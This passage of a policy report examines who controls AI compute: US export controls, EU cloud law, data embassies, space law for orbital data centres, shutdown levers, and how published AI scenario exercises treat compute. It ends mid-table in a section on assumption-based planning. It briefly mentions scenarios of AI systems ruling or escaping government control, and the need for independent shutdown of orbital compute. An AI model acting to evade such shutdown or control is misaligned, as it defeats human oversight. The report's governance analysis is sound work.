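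This arrangement is common. More than three-fifths of the sovereign AI projects in the CNAS tracker have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. But the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, so governments may be starting to rely more on their own firms.

### Permits and power

The host government has the most leverage before construction. It can refuse a project, as legislators in Virginia want to do, or offer a faster grid connection in return for conditions, as Japan plans to. Once the site is running, the company can't move its substation, so the government can tighten the terms. But the chips need replacing every few years, and a company that dislikes the new terms can put the next set in another country. A host keeps its influence only if it still has something to offer, such as electricity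 that neighbouring countries can't match.

### American export controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, had said in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

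A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying "significant compute" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

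An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them, drawing about a megawatt, to reach the threshold. A Blackwell chip scores more than twice as much. Oracle would reach the threshold if it rented about a twelfth of the Abu Dhabi chips to Chinese-owned companies. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, and the rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips arrive.

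The same rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. The requirements don't apply to buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule will probably leave compute where it is but put more of it under the control of American companies.

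For many other countries, access is wider than the US government once planned. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers but which the Trump administration never enforced. It also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. Current policy therefore falls between the "wide" and "allies only" levels in the five scenarios. It could also change quickly, since BIS skipped the usual advance notice for this rule, which took effect three days after it was filed. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

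Export licences give Washington bargaining power. The Decoder reports that the UAE excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. The threat behind such a deal is to withhold future chips, since an export licence doesn't let Washington switch off chips already installed. That threat is serious while the industry is growing fast. If compute elsewhere kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that got no new chips for two years would have about a sixth of the compute it would have had by keeping pace.

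The American government can also restrict access to a model without controlling the hardware it runs on. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, "whether inside or outside the United States". *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department had lifted the restriction by 1 July without explaining it, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). A Japanese company would have lost access even if the models were running in Tokyo. Domestic data centres therefore protect a country against losing foreign compute, but not against losing a foreign model that its companies depend on.

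### Europe's proposed law

The EU is trying to gain more control through construction and purchasing. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years (European Commission, 2026) and would speed up permits in "acceleration zones". The Commission presented the proposal on 3 June 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November, so it does not yet bind anyone.

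Its rules on control apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four levels of assurance:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no outside interference |

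The levels move roughly from territory to company to supply chain, but the requirements may be weaker than the labels suggest. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, find that level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers. At level 3 the Commission could admit companies from "associated third countries". About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. They also find that the proposal excludes hardware from the sovereignty assessment. This seems to conflict with Grosswald's account, in which the top level effectively requires European hardware, but Warso and Irion analyze the provisions more closely, so their reading deserves more weight. If they are right, the Act would do little about the chip layer, where Europe is weakest.

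National governments would decide which level each part of their public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Planners can't yet assume that France and Ireland would choose the same levels.

### Foreign access and data embassies

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can require American companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world, including in Europe. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, reports that Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee protection from the American authorities, even for data in France. Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed laws that let it demand data from its companies abroad.

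American companies now sell "sovereign" services in response. These give customers more control over where data is kept and how models run, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* observes that they often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. For example, a local company might hold the encryption keys while the software updates still come from the American provider.

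A data embassy applies one state's law on another's soil. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records on servers in Luxembourg, in premises that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian consent. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing by letting data centres on Saudi land operate under the law of a foreign customer's country.

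This arrangement would appeal to a country with slow grid connections because it could run servers on foreign electricity under its own laws. But it depends on the host continuing to respect the agreement. Estonia's servers hold backups, and their host, Luxembourg, is a close ally in the EU and NATO. A country that ran most of its AI in the Gulf would be trusting its host with far more, and legal immunity would not protect the servers from a missile attack. If the operator were American, the CLOUD Act would still apply.

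### The law in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out territorial claims in space, so a satellite passing over Brazil is not in Brazilian territory. Article VI instead makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

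Companies cannot pick just any country as the state of registry, because the Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to register the satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite or arranges for its launch, or one whose territory or facility the rocket uses. If several countries qualify, they agree on one. For example, if a Japanese company bought a launch from SpaceX in Texas, both Japan and the United States could be launching states, and Japan could register the satellite. A country without its own cheap rocket can therefore have jurisdiction over orbital compute, as long as its companies own satellites and someone will launch them.

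When they issue licences, the FAA mainly considers launch safety and the FCC mainly considers radio use, so neither exists to supervise which AI models run on board a satellite. Other countries normally have some influence because a satellite company needs their permission to use radio frequencies on their territory. Those permissions do not cover lasers, which Starmind would use to send nearly all its data. A government could still refuse a ground station on its soil, but SpaceX could bring the data down in America and send it on by undersea cable.

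Suppose a hospital in Lyon sends patient scans to an AI model on a SpaceX satellite registered in the United States. The United States has jurisdiction over the satellite under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, and over SpaceX as an American company. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court could order SpaceX to hand over the scans.

European law also applies, because the hospital is in France. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) explain in *In orbit*, an International Bar Association article, that processing on a satellite registered outside the EU might count as an international transfer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Unless the EU had recognised the receiving country's protections as adequate, the hospital and SpaceX might need extra safeguards, which are hard to apply to real-time automated processing. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems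 in the EU. Regulators could forbid the hospital to use the service or fine SpaceX (by up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for GDPR breaches), but they could not enter or seize the satellite.

The hospital would be in almost the same position if it used a data centre in Texas. But if orbital compute replaced a data centre in Ireland, Europe would lose the ability to inspect the machines and shut them down. How much control a government loses when compute moves to orbit therefore depends on where the compute would otherwise have been.

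Article 27 of the proposed EU Space Act would allow companies to supply "space-based data" in the EU only if it came from satellites in a Union registry. Lupi and de Sá e Frade think the definition of that term may cover some orbital data centres, but the text was still changing in July 2026. If the final law covered the Lyon hospital's results, SpaceX would have to register its satellites with the EU or stop selling to European customers. In the five scenarios, a dispute over this requirement would be a sign that foreign acceptance of registry jurisdiction was failing.

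### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that orbital processors will be "Legal Ghost Ships", out of reach of democratic audits and subpoenas. He says no court on Earth can seize them, and the United States has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law. Lupi and de Sá e Frade disagree. They write that satellites are "not in a regulatory vacuum", because the country that registers a satellite provides a first layer of law and other rules apply on top.

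Sharma is right about inspection and seizure by outsiders, but wrong that no state can exercise clear oversight. An American subpoena to SpaceX works wherever the servers are, so a French regulator would find them much harder to oversee than an American one would. He also misreads Article VI of the treaty, which does not assign supervision to the launching state.

Lupi and de Sá e Frade acknowledge gaps, however. The Liability Convention makes launching states pay for physical damage, such as a satellite falling on a house, but it does not cover lost data or interrupted service. If the hospital lost its scans, it would have to rely on its contract. Nobody has tested how the GDPR applies to processing in orbit.

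Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, wants regulators to treat data on satellites like ships on the high seas, which follow the law of the country where they are registered (*‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). An American-licensed satellite would count as American soil for privacy and export rules. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down, not when a satellite passes overhead. To qualify, operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

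The part about passing overhead is close to existing law and would settle a worry that seems to deter banks and other cautious customers. Foreign governments would have to concede much more to accept the rest. The GDPR protects Europeans' data after it leaves Europe, and under Yaffe's rule that protection would stop at the antenna. The United States could adopt the rule but could not make the EU accept it. The comparison with shipping is also imperfect, because ships eventually enter port, where other countries can inspect them. Yaffe's company would benefit commercially from having one regulator instead of many.

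### Inspecting, reporting, guarding and shutting down

Most proposals for governing advanced AI assume that somebody can find out how much compute a company is using and what for. At a data center on the ground, the host country's inspectors can count the chips and compare the electricity bill with what the operator has reported. Nobody can visit orbital compute after launch, so the best places to inspect it are the factory and the launch site. Foreign governments would have no right to attend those inspections unless they negotiated one. They could track the satellites from the ground and estimate the maximum power available from the size of the solar panels, but they could not see what the chips were doing.

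Sharma, a critic of orbital data centres, and Yaffe, an executive who hopes to profit from them, broadly agree on the remedy. Sharma wants monitoring software built into the hardware to prove compliance, which is similar to Yaffe's cryptographic check. They disagree about who would receive the proof. Yaffe's version mainly has to satisfy the flag state, while Sharma wants international law to require it.

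Reporting duties are easier to extend to orbit because they apply to companies. Richardson and colleagues describe how cloud operators could keep records of AI developers' use of compute, check their commitments and enforce regulations on a government's behalf. The US government could require such records from SpaceX for computing in orbit as easily as from Oracle for computing in Abu Dhabi. The UN's register of space objects could not replace these records, because states have to give only basic details such as the launch date, orbit and general function. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes Europe's proposed monitoring of computing capacity and demand. Officials would learn little about orbital capacity from this monitoring unless they also collected figures from foreign suppliers.

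The host government is both a protector of the chips and a risk to them. The UAE's police and air defences guard the chips in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE could seize them after a serious quarrel. A developer that moved a valuable model to orbit would escape both local attacks and seizure by a host. It would still have to protect its own control centre, because an intruder could reach the model through it without physical access to the chips.

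The largest difference is in how governments can shut a data centre down. If the operator of one on the ground refuses an order or loses control of its systems, the authorities can cut off the electricity. A satellite carries its own power supply. The state of registry can order the company to switch it off, and other governments can block ground stations and payments, which would stop most of the service to their own users. But if the company couldn't or wouldn't send the command, no government could stop the chips without attacking the satellite. Having fewer parties able to interrupt a service is an advantage to a ministry that fears losing it, but a ministry that fears a dangerous AI system has reason to require an independent shutdown channel as a condition of the licence, before launch.

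### One company with the rockets and an AI laboratory

SpaceX merged with xAI, which develops frontier AI models, in early 2026. The combined company may therefore control the cheapest way to put compute in orbit while competing with the companies that want to use it. It could charge these competitors more, make them wait for launches, or learn about their plans from their bookings.

Parrack and Moorhouse's cost estimates give some idea of how much this could matter. If SpaceX paid about $100 per kilogram for its own launches and charged rivals $250, a gigawatt of compute in orbit for five years would cost SpaceX $35.0 billion, 27% less than the $48.2 billion its rivals would pay. But the rivals could stay on the ground and generate their own power for $36.8 billion, which would reduce SpaceX's advantage to $1.8 billion, or 5%. If SpaceX's launch cost fell to $50 per kilogram, its advantage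 over rivals on the ground would be $6.5 billion, or 18%.

The option of building data centers on the ground protects SpaceX's rivals only if they can use it. In the orbital build-out scenario, they would face a long wait to build in the United States, so getting a place on a rocket could matter more than its price. The danger is that SpaceX would launch its own satellites before theirs.

Several points weigh against this concern. SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which compete with Starlink, and Lupi and de Sá e Frade mention plans for it to launch data centres with Google. That record is encouraging, but SpaceX had Falcon 9 launches to sell at the time and might behave differently if Starships were scarce. Blue Origin or a Chinese company may also catch up, but Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that this would take three to five years, long enough for SpaceX to take the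 best orbits and sign the largest customers. SpaceX also needs chips, for which it has to compete with everyone else.

The American government could also intervene by attaching fair-access conditions to launch and satellite licences or by bringing a competition case. It might hesitate because it relies on SpaceX for astronaut flights, military launches and other services. Fair access among American companies would do little to help Japan or France, because they would still depend on an American rocket and on the American government's permission to use it.

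### Who holds which lever

The US government keeps some influence in all five scenarios, even when most new compute is abroad. The host government's influence varies much more. It is greatest when developers have to compete for sites outside the United States, and smallest when the machines are in orbit.

| Scenario | Permits and power | Supply of chips | Orders to the operator | Ability to shut machines down |
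|---|---|---|---|---|
| American concentration | US federal, state and local governments | Washington, which lets only allies buy the best chips | Washington | US authorities and the operator |
| Dispersal abroad | Host governments, in competition with one another | Mostly American chip makers, with few licence limits | Washington for American clouds; host governments for all sites on their soil | Host governments and operators |
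| Separate blocs | Host governments within each bloc; Washington or Beijing for launches | Washington in one bloc, Beijing in the other | The operator's home government; each bloc disputes the other's authority in orbit | Host governments on Earth; operators in orbit |
| Orbital build-out | US launch and satellite regulators; host governments for ground stations | Mostly American chip makers; SpaceX controls most places on rockets | Washington, as state of registry; other governments only through access to their markets | The operator, by choice or on Washington's orders |
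| Demand shortfall | Host governments, but with few applicants to bargain with | Buyers, since chip makers have unsold stock | Home governments of the surviving cloud companies, and host governments | Host governments and operators; lenders can also force closures by withdrawing credit |

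## What have existing scenario exercises assumed about compute?

Governments, think tanks and companies have published several sets of AI scenarios since 2025. A ministry that wants to know who might control compute in 2035 could use these instead of writing its own. Most focus on how capable AI will become and which country will lead, so they treat compute as a limit on progress or as a national asset. They rarely consider where the machines are or whose law applies there. Only Europe 2031 gives figures by region, and none of the sets examined here includes compute in orbit.

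### Compute as a limit on progress

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* for officials in every British department. More than 70 experts helped with the original 2023 version, which began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that are important and hard to predict. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

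For the June 2026 edition, the team rewrote the scenarios and the evidence behind them, and replaced one scenario with a new one, Augmented Growth. It also separated job losses from adoption, which made a sixth uncertainty, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six:

| | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
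| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios include compute under capability, as one of the things that could slow AI down. In Open Frontier, for example, export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of chips. In Augmented Growth, demand exceeds what power grids and data centres can supply, so organisations have to choose where to use AI.

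Location matters most in Transformation Economy. High energy prices and planning rules hold back data centres in Britain, so the country relies more on European cloud companies and the profits go abroad. This scenario would be useful to a British compute planner, but location is a detail of the story and not one of its six uncertainties. The planner therefore can't vary where the data centres are and see what else changes.

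In the high-adoption scenarios, the team also assumes that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. The month the scenarios came out, the US government issued an order against foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which showed how easily Britain could lose that access.

The scores do let a planner partly separate politics from technology. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but cooperation is at its maximum in one and its minimum in the other. But the most capable AI appears only with the least cooperation, because the team expects rapid progress to encourage an arms race. The cooperation score mainly reflects shared safety standards, military rivalry and the stability of supply chains, so a planner can't use it to work out whether a British regulator could inspect a server in Norway.

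*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios are intended for policymakers and run to about 2029, each with two possible endings. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. They then used morphological analysis to rule out combinations in which pairs or triplets of answers conflicted, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

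The nine factors include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether the American lead over China is under a year, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. None concerns where compute is located. The team considered chip shortages and a Chinese move against Taiwan, but classed both as "upstream", meaning they matter through their effects on other factors. That makes sense for a study of how AI develops, but it leaves out something important for a study of location, because a blockade of Taiwan would also change which countries could equip their data centres.

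The Centre for Future Generations also excluded any future in which the United States and China race for a decisive advantage but AI has not automated much of AI research. The team reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a high enough security priority without that acceleration. This rule removes a quarter of all combinations, 128 of the 512. It applies only to a race with large government projects on both sides, so it does not rule out ordinary trade restrictions. But a planner who borrowed it could miss a version of the separate-blocs scenario in which AI improves slowly and the two countries still divide the world's chip supply.

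The omission is odd because the think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, warns in *The future of AI* that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, at the expense of the EU in particular.

### Compute as national power

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight geopolitical scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. It assumes that AGI can be built. The scenarios vary by whether a single actor or several lead its development, and by which of four outcomes follows: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. The scenarios, which the team tested and revised through 26 interviews, are for American policymakers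 and have no fixed date.

Compute helps determine which of the eight scenarios comes about. Only a few governments and companies can build AGI if it needs huge data centres and export controls hold, but many can if chips spread widely or training becomes cheap. In "The Wild Frontier", export controls fail and other producers catch up, so even non-state groups run powerful systems. In "The New '90s", the American government directs development at home and decides which other countries may share the benefits.

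One scenario, "The Corked Bottle", depends on someone being able to inspect AI hardware. An AI accident leads governments to sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both evade it and keep funding powerful AGI because the potential advantage is so large, and patchy verification leaves every side suspicious of the others. Pavel and colleagues don't consider putting chips in orbit, which would make evasion easier.

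Pavel and colleagues distinguish their scenarios mainly by who develops AGI, not by where the chips are. They would count an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi towards American strength and leave out the Emirati government's ability to cut off its electricity. They vary governance more than most exercises do, because they hold capability roughly constant. AGI arrives in six of the eight scenarios, under arrangements that range from an alliance of democracies to rule by the AI systems themselves.

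RAND also runs crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series called Day After AGI, in which participants face an emergency for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. This format would suit a sudden loss of foreign compute better than a written scenario would, because participants have to decide who acts first.

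Shell's planners, by contrast, care about data centres because of how much energy they will use. The company added AI to its long-running scenarios in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) and revised them a year later. The current three combine stories with figures for energy use and emissions up to 2100. In Surge, AI drives an economic boom, while in Archipelagos, countries put their own security first and growth is slower. Horizon instead starts from the assumption that society tries to limit warming to 1.5°C and explores what that would take. Shell publishes all three, but according to *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), their purpose is to make the company's own managers consider even remote possibilities.

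Shell's scenario summaries treat data centres as a source of electricity demand and don't say which countries will have them. They also pair an AI boom with relaxed governments and slower progress with suspicious ones, though a compute planner might want to vary technology and politics separately. In Surge, governments tolerate security problems in hardware and data because the economic benefits meet more urgent needs, according to *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a Shell slide presentation (Wood, 2025). In Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hold technology back. Neither scenario describes the combination seen in 2026, when compute was growing very fast while the United States tightened its export rules.

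### Europe 2031's regional shares

Europe 2031 is a story for European policymakers about Europe's place in AI, with an accompanying compute forecast. Its default scenario follows current policy. In an alternative, which the story's epilogue only hints at, Europe decides in 2026 to build far more compute.

*Europe 2031* adapts its compute forecast from *AI 2027*, a detailed story about rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The compute figures in *AI 2027* don't depend on its other predictions about AI, so *Europe 2031* could borrow them separately. The AI Futures Project expected 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. *Europe 2031* forecasts slower growth because it expects a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Worldwide AI compute used to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and now grows by a factor of about 2.2, which *Europe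 2031* expects to fall to 1.25 by 2031.

Starting from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, and letting the growth factor fall by the same proportion each year, the calculation is roughly:

30 × 2.2 × 1.91 × 1.66 × 1.44 × 1.25 ≈ 377 GW

This is very close to the published 373 GW. It implies about 300 GW in 2030, nearly a third less than *AI 2027* had.

The forecasters check the total against the supply of lithography machines. They expect about 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Giving half of that capacity to AI chips would yield 390 to 430 GW. The forecast requires 343 GW of new compute, or about 40% to 44% of the machines' capacity. That is physically possible but leaves little room for other shortages, such as memory.

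The regional shares come from different kinds of evidence:

| Region | Default share in 2031 | Approximate GW | Basis | Share in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a little under 70% | 255 | what remains after the others | about 60% |
| China | 15% | 56 | forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 21 | a list of existing and announced sites | 15% |
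| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 | announced projects, plus a judgement about smaller ones | slightly below 11% |

Europe's figure is the most detailed. The forecasters listed every AI data centre of at least 10 MW that they could find in the news and company announcements. The listed capacity grows from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, with 37% of it in France. They acknowledge that some announced projects will never open and that others aren't public yet, and think the two errors partly cancel out.

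The balance between those errors probably changes over time. Because construction is quick, developers may not yet have announced many of the sites that will open in 2031. The worldwide total doesn't have this problem, because it comes from chip supply. In the default scenario, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls back to about 5%. Part of that fall may reflect how far ahead companies announce their plans.

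In the alternative, Europe has 15% of 373 GW, or about 56 GW. That is 35 GW more than in the default, and most of it would open in 2030 and 2031. The forecasters suggest building in the Nordic countries, France and Iberia for their power supplies, and on old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have gigawatt-scale grid connections. Reusing those connections would help most in Germany, the slowest country in the Carnegie model.

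The worldwide total is the same in both versions because, the forecasters argue, chip factories are already working close to capacity, so any extra chips for Europe must come from other regions. They subtract about 9 percentage points from the United States, 1.5 from China and a little from everyone else, slightly more in total than Europe gains. The argument holds as long as chips are scarcer than power. If American sites were storing chips until they got electricity, faster power connections in Europe could also raise the worldwide total. The forecasters mention this possibility but are unsure of the size or even the direction of the effect.

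### Which input matters most

The American share is calculated as a remainder, so an error anywhere else in the forecast changes it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their defaults.

| Change | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 68% |
| Half of Europe's 21 GW is never built | 2.8% | 71% |
| China's share stays at today's 11.5% | 5.6% | 72% |
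| The rest of the world builds only the 24 GW of very large projects already announced | 5.6% | 73% |
| Growth slows a year earlier, so the world total is 214 GW | 9.8% | 56% |

The growth rate matters most. If growth slowed a year earlier than forecast, with each year taking the following year's growth factor, the world would have 214 GW in 2031, over 40% less than forecast. In the last row, Europe and the rest of the world still complete the same projects and China keeps its 15% share, so most of the shortfall is in the United States.

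That may be the wrong way to divide a shortage. If chip makers cut every region's deliveries by the same proportion, the percentages wouldn't change, but if American companies outbid everyone else, Europe's share would fall. Europe 2031 leaves open how a shortage would be divided among regions, so a planner has to decide that before using the 5% or the 15%.

The total is also the most disputed input. McKinsey projected at most 219 GW for data centres of all kinds in 2030, while Europe 2031's path implies about 300 GW for AI alone. A figure near 214 GW is therefore well within the range of published forecasts.

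The choice of unit matters less, but measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. The forecasters use gigawatts because policymakers need to plan power supplies, and because the main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same kinds of chips. If the efficiency gap stays as it is, the default shares of computing power would be about 75% for the United States and 7% for China.

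The shares also mix location with ownership. The starting figure for China comes from a database of who owns the chips, whereas the European figure counts data centres in Europe, whoever owns them. A Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia could count towards both China and the rest of the world.

Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. But its alternative relies partly on American companies investing more in Europe. If those companies owned most of the extra 35 GW, the US government could still give them orders, and Europe would gain less protection than a 15% share suggests.

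### A shared blind spot

| Exercise | Scenarios | Horizon | Location of compute | Orbit | Does governance vary independently of capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 5 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | An occasional output | Absent | Partly: both extremes of cooperation at medium capability, only the lowest at high capability |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 2 endings each | About 2029 | Absent from the nine factors | Absent from the nine factors | Partly: no US–China race unless AI speeds up AI research |
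| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | 8 | No date | Absent as a factor; national access to chips is an input | Absent | Largely, because AGI arrives in most scenarios |
| Shell | 3 | 2100 | Absent from the summaries | Absent from the summaries | No: the AI boom and relaxed governments come together |
| Europe 2031 | 2 | 2031 | An output by default, an input in the alternative | Absent: four regions on Earth share the whole total | Only European policy varies |

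Leaving out orbital compute was reasonable for the scenario sets that stop around 2030. Özcan et al. and Pavel et al. also published before Google announced its plan for orbital chips in November 2025, and the British team finished five months before Starship reached orbit. In Forethought's slow case, operators would launch 4 GW in 2031, only about 1% of Europe 2031's total. In its fast case, however, up to 100 GW would be running in orbit by the end of 2030, a third of the world total that Europe 2031's path implies for that year.

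The omission is harder to defend over Shell's horizon. Ten gigawatts of compute running all year in orbit would use about 88 TWh that power stations on Earth would not have to supply, so a large orbital industry would change the demand figures that Shell's managers rely on.

A more serious gap is that none of these exercises lets a planner change who governs compute while keeping it in the same place. They include futures in which governments lose control because AI companies or the AI systems themselves have become too powerful, but none in which a data centre operates normally and is still out of a regulator's reach. Of the six common planning assumptions, the exercises test American leadership, export controls and growing demand fairly well. The futures in which governments lose control are only an indirect test of the assumption that a host state can regulate, and none of the exercises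 tests the assumption that orbit stays marginal.

Agreement between the exercises is weak evidence that the gap doesn't matter, because the exercises draw on one another. The Centre for Future Generations drew on Shell's scenarios and earlier RAND work, exchanged feedback with the *AI 2027* team, and used the British government's 2023 scenarios to support its method. Europe 2031 uses the AI Futures Project's work for both total world compute and China's share.

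Each team gives sensible reasons for what it left out. The British team kept its scenarios broad so that any department could use them. Özcan and colleagues limited the number of scenarios to suit busy readers, and chose factors that would change major decisions about AI. Pavel and colleagues looked for the most consequential outcomes, and warn that their set may reproduce the blind spots of the experts they interviewed, most of whom specialised in AI. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the "tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", which could apply to compute in orbit, an idea unfamiliar to nearly everyone in 2025.

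Planners can add location and jurisdiction to existing scenarios without starting again. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the *AI Scenarios 2030* futures in a similar way. It assumed AI would be highly capable, reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties for hospitals and care, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. An energy or technology ministry could do the same for compute. It could write two versions of the Transformation Economy scenario, one in which Britain rents compute located in France and another in which that compute is on American satellites. Job losses and AI capability would be the same in both, but Britain would send a request to inspect the machines to the French government in the first and to the US government in the second.

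## How is a plan tested against the scenarios?

A ministry can test its plan against borrowed scenarios or its own by looking for assumptions in the plan that would be false in one of them, running a model of the plan through hundreds of futures, or scoring a few options in each scenario and comparing them. Scoring produces a winner, but a single doubtful number can change which option wins.

To compare the methods, we can apply them to an invented country with about 20 million people, a fairly reliable grid and an alliance with the United States. It makes neither advanced chips nor rockets. It wants dependable AI compute for its hospitals, universities and companies by 2035. Its energy ministry has drafted a plan to build 1 GW of data centres at home, along with new publicly funded power lines, and to lease any spare space to foreign cloud companies.

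### Assumption-Based Planning

Researchers at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning around 1990 for the US Army, which was trying to work out how it would fight up to 30 years later. Extending current trends, the Army's usual method, was little help for so uncertain a period. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from a plan that already exists and take it through five steps:

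1. Find the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Set signposts that would show one of them failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Planners can find many assumptions by reading the plan, but the unwritten ones tend to matter more. In the Army's draft doctrine, the researchers found 15 stated assumptions and eight unstated ones. Of the examples they give, only the unstated ones arguably mattered enough to change the doctrine. To find unstated assumptions, they suggest taking something the organisation says it will do and asking what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a good place to start, because an army could sensibly choose the opposite. Planners would learn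 little from a promise to produce excellent soldiers, because every army wants them.

An assumption can concern something important without being load-bearing. The Army assumed it would fight alongside allies and had spent heavily preparing to do so, but it would have fought in much the same way without them. If its long-range weapons had stopped working, however, the whole doctrine would have been at risk of failing.

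An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could break it before the end of the planning period. For decades the U.S. Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. European governments could have asked it to leave, or American voters could have wanted the troops home. The assumption actually broke because the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have seemed the most plausible cause beforehand.

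To get experts thinking beyond current trends, the researchers asked 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before deciding what the Army should look like. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough militarily to enforce sanctions. The researchers could tell from the questions alone which changes the experts thought could affect the Army. A compute ministry could easily run the same exercise. Officials who imagined waking in 2036 might ask whether anyone other than SpaceX sells cheap launches, or whether their hospitals can still use American models.

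### The six assumptions

The six common planning assumptions give the invented ministry a starting list for its plan to build at home.

| Assumption | Would its failure force a major change of plan? | What could plausibly break it by 2036? |
|---|---|---|
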